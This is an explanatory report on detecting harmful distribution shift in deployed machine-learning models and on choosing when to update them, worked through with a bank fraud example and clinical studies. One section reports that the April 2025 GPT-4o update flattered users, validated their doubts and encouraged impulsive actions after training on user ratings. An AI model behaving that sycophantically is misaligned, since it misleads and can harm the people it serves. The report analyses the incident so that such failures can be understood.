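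The first large experiment tested the method on more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four datasets on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. On average, it detected 83% of the shifts that the same test would have found using true outcomes, and 11% of its alarms were false.

They also used American census data, which vary naturally between places and years. For each state, they trained a model on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and to years up to 2018. Only 1.9% of alarms were false, but the method detected just 48% of the harmful shifts. The average alarm came 427 cases after the shift began. An alarm in this experiment was therefore good evidence of harm, but a model could not be assumed safe because no alarm had sounded. Some of the missed shifts may have been trivial, because any increase in error counted as harmful.

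### Correcting generated labels with a few true ones

A few true outcomes remove the need to trust an error predictor. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to label the many cases with unknown outcomes, and then correct its bias with a small sample of true labels:

estimated error rate = rate from generated labels + (true rate − rate from generated labels, both on the checked cases)

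Suppose a language model marks 1,500 answers from a question-answering system and judges 10% of them wrong. People then mark a random sample of 100 other answers and find 14 wrong, while the language model judges 9 of those 100 wrong. The estimated error rate is 10% + (14% − 9%) = 15%.

This estimate is correct on average however poorly the language model marks, because the checked answers measure its bias. A better marker makes the estimate more precise, and the method can learn to give a poor marker less weight. Zhang and colleagues compare the running average of these estimates with a threshold, as in the Podkopaev–Ramdas test. The limit on false alarms holds whatever the marker or the kind of drift, but the checked cases must be a random sample of current ones.

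In the experiments, each time step supplied one case with a true label and 15 without. An image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures, and a small language model received harder questions from step 200.

| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error passes the limit | Step 600 | Step 280 |
| Alarm using true and generated labels | About step 760 | About step 500 |
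| Alarm using true labels only | About step 800 | About step 530 |

The generated labels shortened the delay by about 20% for images and 12% for questions. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm during the image experiment. On the language task, the average alarm came at about step 450 with the strongest marker and step 509 with the weakest. When there was no harmful change, the false alarm rate on that task stayed below the 15% target.

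These delays would probably be longer at a bank. The main settings allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm over the life of the monitor, and a stricter limit would delay true alarms. The true labels also arrived immediately, whereas a bank would have to pay investigators to obtain them.

### Separating population change from pipeline faults

If nobody can get new outcomes quickly, pipeline records can at least help choose the right assumption. What Leest and colleagues call counterfactual model testing reproduces today's conditions on old cases with known outcomes.

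Suppose the bank's logs show that the hourly payment count failed for half the cards. The engineers set the count to zero for a random half of the cards in the old data. They give more weight to old payments that resemble today's, judging resemblance only by features that the fault did not affect. They run the model on the altered data and compare its decisions with the known outcomes. In the earlier example, this would give the correct recall of 52% instead of 69%. The engineers can then repeat the calculation with the count restored to estimate how much a repair would help.

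Leest and colleagues inserted faults into real datasets whose populations also differed. When data were missing in 12 public datasets, the method's estimate of the F1 score was off by an average of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting alone and 4.8 for assuming nothing had changed. On loan defaults with missing data, however, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate.

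They also followed the model from their music-streaming example over 12 weeks, with five inserted faults. In week 6 a join failed for many customers, but repairing it would have gained little, while correcting a changed table of payment types would have gained the most. A team with one engineer available could use estimates of these gains to decide what to fix first.

In week 8, however, the method missed a sharp fall in the model's performance. The share of customers leaving had nearly doubled from the week before, for unknown reasons, and the model would have performed worse even without the inserted faults. A change in P(y | x) would explain the miss, because the method assumes that the relationship between comparable customers and their outcomes has not changed.

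The experiments measure how accurate the estimates are, but not alarm rates or detection delays. In the main tests, the researchers also knew which faults they had inserted. The estimates became less accurate when some faults went unidentified, as is likely in a real pipeline.

### Drift and error in practice

Several studies have measured how well changes in the inputs track changes in error. In *McUDI* (2024), Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues predicted failures of hard disks and computing jobs. They compared each week of disk data and each day of job data with earlier data, and called a period harmful if the model's error rate had changed significantly. The number of features that had changed did not indicate whether a period was harmful.

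The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did no better. It passed only 9% of the harmless weeks for disks and none of the harmless days for jobs. The average of its success rates on harmful and harmless periods was 41% for disks and 45% for jobs, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. In a separate retraining experiment, the test flagged all 25 weeks of disk data, which does not quite fit the 9%. In both cases, it gave little help in deciding when to retrain. When the test covered only the features that mattered most to the model, it passed 44% of the harmless disk weeks but only 1% of the harmless job days. A study in the next section also found that drift alone did not explain why models got worse.

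A detected change is not always harmful, partly because a model can ignore much of what changes. A neural network converts an X-ray into a long list of internal numbers and uses them to calculate a probability for each condition. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, changed these numbers in two chest X-ray classifiers in six ways that left every output the same. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm for all six changes, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

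They then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, for example by blurring or rotating them. The internal monitor raised an alarm for 97% of the altered sets, compared with 52% for the output monitor. Yet the size of the internal change predicted the increase in the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, no better than assuming the average increase for every set. The change in the average predicted probabilities predicted it with less than half the error. The ranking reversed for some other measures of harm. An internal measure best predicted a fall in AUC, for example, so an operator has to decide which kind of harm matters before choosing a monitor.

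The alterations were artificial, and neither classifier met the quality standard that Badea and colleagues had set in advance. Two better classifiers gave the same result when only the internal numbers changed, so poor quality is unlikely to explain the result.

#### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a group of hospitals in Ontario. The average AUC of its classifier, which looked for 14 findings, hardly changed when COVID-19 arrived, but a test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the drift after a delay. People sometimes cite the study as evidence that drift detection finds changes that performance monitoring misses.

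This shows that AUC can miss drift, but not that the drift was harmful. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so the AUC did not directly measure how well the classifier handled patients with COVID-19. The classifier may have given misleading results for many of them, or continued to find the other conditions just as accurately. The labels are also uncertain, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports and could have made more mistakes as the reports changed.

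Kore and colleagues recommend using a drift alarm as a signal to collect new labels and re-evaluate the model. That seems the best use for it, since the alarm then doesn't have to distinguish harmful drift from harmless drift. But the test still needs enough images to detect drift at all. When they artificially increased the share of men, it detected a 40% increase with 4,000 images on each side of the comparison, but with 500 it missed even the largest increase they tried. A small hospital could take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

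### What checking 500 payments buys

The bank can check some outcomes without waiting for an alarm. Suppose investigators phone cardholders about 500 payments a day. At three minutes a call, this takes 25 hours, or about a day's work for three people.

If the bank chooses the payments at random, it finds about one fraud a day on average, and none on 37% of days. After 30 days the sample contains about 14,970 honest payments, enough to estimate the 1% rate of wrongful blocks to within about 0.16 percentage points. But it contains only about 30 frauds, so the estimate of recall has a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Reducing that margin to three points would take nearly two years.

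The bank can find far more frauds by concentrating on payments it blocked or nearly blocked. Suppose the 20,000 highest-scoring payments it lets through each day contain 240 of the 400 missed frauds.

| Payments | Number per day | Frauds among them | Checks per day | Frauds found per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 11,580 | 1,600 | 100 | 13.8 |
| Let through, highest scores | 20,000 | 240 | 300 | 3.6 |
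| Let through, all others | 968,420 | 160 | 100 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 17.4 |

Suppose recall falls to 60%, so that missed frauds double in both groups of payments let through. In a week, the checks of high-scoring payments find about 50 frauds instead of 25, a rise that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The random sample finds about three missed frauds instead of one or two. If the bank corrects the problem after a week, rather than on day 46 when disputes have begun to reveal it, it prevents about 15,600 more frauds.

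Checking blocked payments also helps. In the harmful scenario described earlier, the bank would find about 10 frauds in two days instead of 28. The number could also fall this much because thieves were less active, so the bank would have to compare it with the results for payments it let through.

Weighted sampling does not give a good estimate of all missed fraud. Each check among the 968,420 ordinary payments represents 9,684 payments, so finding one fraud there would add 9,684 to that day's estimated total. If the 400 extra frauds a day all looked like ordinary payments, these checks would find one about every two and a half weeks, so the bank would have to wait for the disputes. The two-worlds problem remains wherever the bank checks too few cases, and until the disputes arrive, only limits on individual losses reduce the harm.

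The bank also has to weight its results by the current number of payments in each group. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that always checks 90 men and 10 women because nine in ten of its patients are men. Suppose its model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. The sample gives an error rate of 9.2%. If women later make up nine in ten patients, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the same sample mix still gives 9.2%.

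### A test that would settle the question

Researchers have not yet compared these methods under the conditions that matter to a bank or hospital. The census experiment used natural differences between states and years, but moving models between them made the shift sudden. The Canadian X-rays drifted naturally but had uncertain labels. The music service's customer data also changed naturally, but the faults were simulated.

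A better public test would replay several years of records in their original order, with pipeline logs and every outcome, including outcomes for payments or loan applicants that would normally be refused but were accepted at random. The organisers would set the tolerance for harm in advance and hide each outcome until the replay reached the date it originally arrived. Competing teams could request a limited number of outcomes early, at a stated cost. The results would include the share of harmful changes that each method missed, the delay before each correct alarm and the number of false alarms per year. Missed changes must be reported because a monitor that never raised an alarm would have no false alarms.

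The test would also need many separate harmful changes. If a monitor caught all 10 in a test, its true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 74%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 90%, the monitor would have to catch 29 out of 29. Few organisations have that many well-documented failures, so several would have to pool their records.

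## Whether a frozen model or an updated one is safer

Even when a bank or hospital knows its model has got worse, it has to decide whether to change it. A frozen model becomes less reliable as the data change, but an updated one may have a fault that the old version lacked.

### How frozen models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, simulated ageing on 32 datasets with four standard types of model: linear regression, random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks. (Random forests and gradient boosting both combine many decision trees.) For each of the 128 pairs of model and dataset, they ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each, they trained the model on the year before a random starting date and tested it on data from a random later date. They measured ageing as a ratio:

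relative error = average squared error at the later date / average squared error at the start

The paper reports degradation in 91% of the pairs, or 116 or 117 of the 128. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. In still others, the typical error stayed low but the errors became much more variable, so an operator watching only the average would have missed the problem.

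A few models barely lost accuracy over time. Errors in one hospital-traffic model and one weather model hardly changed over several years, even though the data drifted. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year while a linear regression stayed accurate.

A frozen model's average error can't change if P(x, y) stays the same, so a lasting rise in error requires some change in the data, even if it is too subtle to notice. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift. Their results do show that models differ greatly in how sensitive they are to the same change.

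#### What the 91% counts

The paper gives no threshold for counting a pair as degraded, so a pair whose error rose slightly may count the same as one whose error tripled. The effect of a doubling also depends on the model's starting R², which was between 0.7 and 0.9 for all the models. If the outcomes vary as much as before, doubling the squared error lowers an R² of 0.9 to 0.8, which may still be useful, but lowers an R² of 0.7 to 0.4.

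The choice of tasks also matters. Fifteen of the 32 datasets were about flight delays at American airports and 11 were about share prices. The other six covered waiting times at four outpatient clinics and the weather in Basel. The flight and share datasets are not independent tests, since one storm can delay flights at many airports and one market fall can affect every share. Random forests also have particular trouble with share prices, because they average past outcomes and so cannot predict a price above the highest in their training year.

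On the other hand, the researchers excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the outcome, and including them would probably have made ageing look worse. The 91% could therefore be too high or too low for other tasks. It is not a failure rate for deployed systems, because calculating one would require a sample of systems in use, a tolerance for each, and an account of how their operators maintain them. The study's only health data were the waiting times, yet *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites it, along with one other, for the claim that most clinical models lose substantial effectiveness within years.

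#### A sepsis model over a decade

In *AI Gone Astray* (2022), Yang, Karstens and colleagues built sepsis models from the kinds of input that the companies Epic and Dascena use in their products. They trained the models on the records of intensive-care patients admitted to a Boston hospital in 2008–2010 and tested them on later patients. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

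| Model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Epic's inputs | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Neural network, Epic's inputs without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, Epic's inputs | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression, Epic's inputs without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
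| Neural network, Dascena's inputs (vital signs and age) | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

The first model ended up little better than guessing. A major cause was the hospital's switch in October 2015 to a new set of diagnosis codes, which were not in the model's training data. When the neural network was built without diagnosis codes, its score fell by 0.045 instead of 0.204. Leaving them out barely affected its accuracy when the researchers trained and tested it on a random mix of all the years, where it scored 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without. Translating the new codes into the old ones might also have prevented much of the drop, without any change to the model.

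The codes do not explain everything, because the logistic regression lost about 0.08 with or without them. Clinicians had also begun taking fewer samples for laboratory tests early in a patient's stay. The definition of sepsis depends partly on when they order these tests, so the average recorded onset moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission.

Yang and colleagues did not have the companies' models and did not test retraining. Epic's first version was a regression, so the logistic regression's loss of 0.08 is probably a better guide to that version than the neural network's 0.20.

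#### Accurate models that age quickly

Some models lose accuracy quickly because they fit their training period so closely. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained image classifiers on American school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013 to predict each pupil's recorded sex. Convolutional networks, which pick out small local details, were about 93% accurate on the period they had trained on but only 79% accurate on later years, because they relied on details that changed with fashion. The accuracy of the smallest of the simpler networks fell less, from about 69% to 62%.

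The steadier model was still much less accurate, at 62% against 79%. An operator should compare models by their accuracy at the age when it expects to replace them, not by how fast they decline. The convolutional networks lost their lead on the most distant years, though.

Performance fell less on their other tasks. When sorting scientific abstracts into seven subjects, most models lost only about three points of AUC from a starting level of about 98. But language models can follow the same pattern as the portraits. In 2024, Zhu, Chen and colleagues found in *Is Your LLM Outdated?* that newer versions in several well-known series were better at predicting events but declined faster after release.

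Clinical models vary as much. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in which models that predict death stayed effective for more than a year. In another study, models that predict kidney injury kept ranking patients correctly for nine years, but their probabilities drifted from the true rates. A hospital with such a model could correct the probabilities and keep the ranking, which is a much smaller change than fitting a new model.

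Developers may also be able to build a model that stays accurate for longer without retraining. This would be useful in hospitals, where frequent retraining is often impractical because experts have to label new cases and regulators may have to review the result. Xiong and colleagues fit one model to each past period and one to current data, and treat weighted mixtures of these models as possible futures. They discard mixtures that predict current patients badly, then choose the model that has the best worst-case performance across the rest. They report that their models of suicide risk, based on records from 2005 to 2021, stayed more stable than the alternatives through the pandemic and a change of diagnosis codes. The method should help less with a change unlike anything in the records.

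### How updating can do harm

#### Learning from patients the model helped

A medical model that works well can spoil its own training data, which is a form of performative prediction. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of test results would die without extra care. A model flags them, doctors act, and only 30 die. The hospital then retrains the model on records in which the pattern seems half as dangerous. If the new model stops flagging it, doctors may stop giving the extra care.

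Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with intensive-care records. They divided the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death, and assumed that doctors acting on its warnings saved a certain share of the patients it correctly flagged. They changed the saved patients' recorded outcomes from death to survival, retrained the model on the altered records, and repeated the process.

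When only 5% of correctly flagged patients were saved, retraining the model once lowered its AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. With each version's threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, false alarms rose from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. Performance levelled off after two or three retrainings.

These figures depend partly on a second assumption, that staff who trust the model will neglect some of the patients it clears. To represent this, the simulation changed the outcome from survival to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly cleared. If one patient in ten would otherwise die, this alters nearly as many records as saving lives does, and it makes low-risk patients appear to be at higher risk than they are. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining does damage even with little or no neglect, but their main results include the simulated neglect.

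The comparison also doesn't show whether freezing the model would have been better, because the baseline was a model retrained on unaltered records, not one left unchanged. Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that never updating a model may also degrade it, and Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* notes that retraining can help at first. The simulation is good evidence against retraining a model without accounting for how it affected the records, but much weaker evidence for never retraining.

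Either leaving out patients whose care the model had changed or adding a feature that marks them helped to some extent, but neither fully restored performance. Both require the hospital to record which predictions staff acted on. Freezing one model also does not protect others. In a second simulation, doctors used warnings about kidney injury to save some patients, and a new model trained on the resulting records to predict deaths was less accurate.

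#### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model too quick to flatter users and agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the ratings and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. Before release, the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it.

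The trial with users could not have been an independent check because, like the training, it measured what people liked. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings encourages it, and a flattering model then does well in a test based on their preferences.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty model was a new version released after testing, not one that learned by itself from each conversation. The incident shows that a bad update can pass several kinds of test, but one incident is not enough to estimate how often that happens.

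### Models that change without the operator's choice

An organisation that rents a model over the internet may not control whether it stays frozen. An early study, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), tested two versions of GPT-4 on whether numbers were prime. In March 2023, telling the model to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 24.4 percentage points. By June, the same instruction made almost no difference. For GPT-3.5, an older model, the instruction was slightly harmful in March but raised accuracy by 15.8 points in June. A customer that had tuned its instructions to the March version would have had to tune them again.

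Suppliers now usually let customers choose a named version, but the name does not guarantee identical behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 model services from ten suppliers every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so they looked for lasting shifts in the averages. They found 37 likely changes in 29 of the services.

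The method would cost about $0.14 a year per service at the prices of one popular model, but it needs these probabilities, which many services do not reveal. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without them. It searches for inputs on which two candidates for the next word are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change to the model can change which one it picks.

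Either method detects changes but doesn't show whether they do harm, and new hardware can trigger an alarm just as a new model can. A shop that rents the model behind its refund agent could respond to an alarm by rerunning a fixed set of old requests. The second paper also describes faults in Anthropic's systems that made Claude models' answers worse in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

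### Four updating policies

An operator can never update, update on a schedule, update after an alarm, or update continuously. More frequent updates reduce the harm from ageing but give more chances for a bad update. Under a schedule, if harm grows steadily as the model ages, the average extra harm per day is roughly

growth in daily harm × interval / 2 + expected harm from each update / interval

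Suppose one update in 20 has a fault that lowers the invented bank's recall from 80% to 60%, and later versions keep the fault until the bank discovers it through disputes after 45 days. A faulty update then lets through 18,000 extra frauds, which averages 900 per update across all updates. The table gives the average number of extra frauds per day at two speeds of model ageing.

| Updates | From bad updates alone | Total if recall falls 0.1 points a month | Total if recall falls 1 point a month |
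|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 129 | 129 | 131 |
| Monthly | 30 | 31 | 40 |
| Every three months | 10 | 13 | 40 |
| Yearly | 2.5 | 14.5 | 122.5 |
| Never, over three years | 0 | 36 | 360 |

The best interval between updates is the square root of (2 × the expected harm from each update / the growth in daily harm). That gives 164 days for the slower ageing and 52 for the faster. If the model ages a hundred times faster, the bank should update only ten times as often.

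Trying out each new version for 45 days on 1% of payments, as described earlier, cuts the total from about 11 extra frauds a day to four when the model ages slowly, but hardly changes it when ageing is fast, assuming the best update interval in each case. The trial limits the damage from a faulty version to about 180 extra frauds, but it also delays good versions, which lets through about 30 more frauds a day when ageing is fast and three when it is slow.

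Scheduled updates suit the steady decline in this example. If a model works well for long periods and then fails suddenly, as some of those in the 2022 simulations did, updating it only when an alarm goes off avoids unnecessary updates. But the alarm has to respond to harm, not to every change in the inputs.

| Policy | Speed of drift | Outcome delay | Feedback | Cost of a bad update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
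| Never | Slow compared with the model's planned life | So long that new outcomes are already out of date | Strong, with no record of how the model affected outcomes | Severe or irreversible |
| Scheduled | Steady | Shorter than the time in which the model ages noticeably | Weak, or recorded well enough to correct for | Moderate, with tests that catch most faults |
| Triggered | Long stable periods with sudden changes | Short, or operators can check some cases early | As for scheduled updates | High enough to make unnecessary updates worth avoiding |
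| Continuous | Fast | Seconds to a day | Weak | Small and quickly reversible |

Continuous updating can suit an advertising model because clicks arrive quickly and one badly chosen advertisement does little harm. It does not suit the fraud model, whose outcomes arrive 45 days late. Updating that model every month or two is probably best, with an extra update when confirmed frauds show a sudden change. A change-control plan can allow both the scheduled and the extra updates.

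When a model's decisions affect the data it later receives, freezing it is not always safer. A fraud model may need updates because thieves adapt to it. In a hospital, the greater danger is that an updated model learns from outcomes it has already improved.

### A trial that would compare the policies

None of the studies above compares all four policies on live decisions. The bank could make this comparison by randomly assigning cards to four groups, one for each policy. Each group would have about 500 frauds a day. The bank would retrain each group's model only on that group's payments, to keep one policy's effects out of another's data. After a year, it would compare the money lost to fraud and the cost of wrongful blocks. Randomly released payments would supply outcomes that the models had not influenced.

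Hospitals would have to assign whole sites to a policy, because patients on one ward share the same staff and records. The main outcomes should be deaths and unnecessary treatment. AUC would be misleading, because a patient whom the model helped to save counts as a false alarm. Each site could also run the original model in the background to measure how much its performance had declined on the same patients.

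Such trials would be expensive. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes reusing data to reduce the cost. One of its examples is sepsis prediction, where hospitals often retrain their models. If two versions of a model give the same advice about a patient, the patient should receive the same care with either, so new data are most useful for patients on whom the versions disagree. But reused data cannot show how a new version would change the records used to train later versions.

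A trial would also need enough bad updates to measure their effect. If one update in 20 is bad, an organisation that updates monthly has a 54% chance of having no bad updates in a year. Ten such organisations would expect about six bad updates between them. They should start at different times, so that one event such as a pandemic does not decide the result for all of them.
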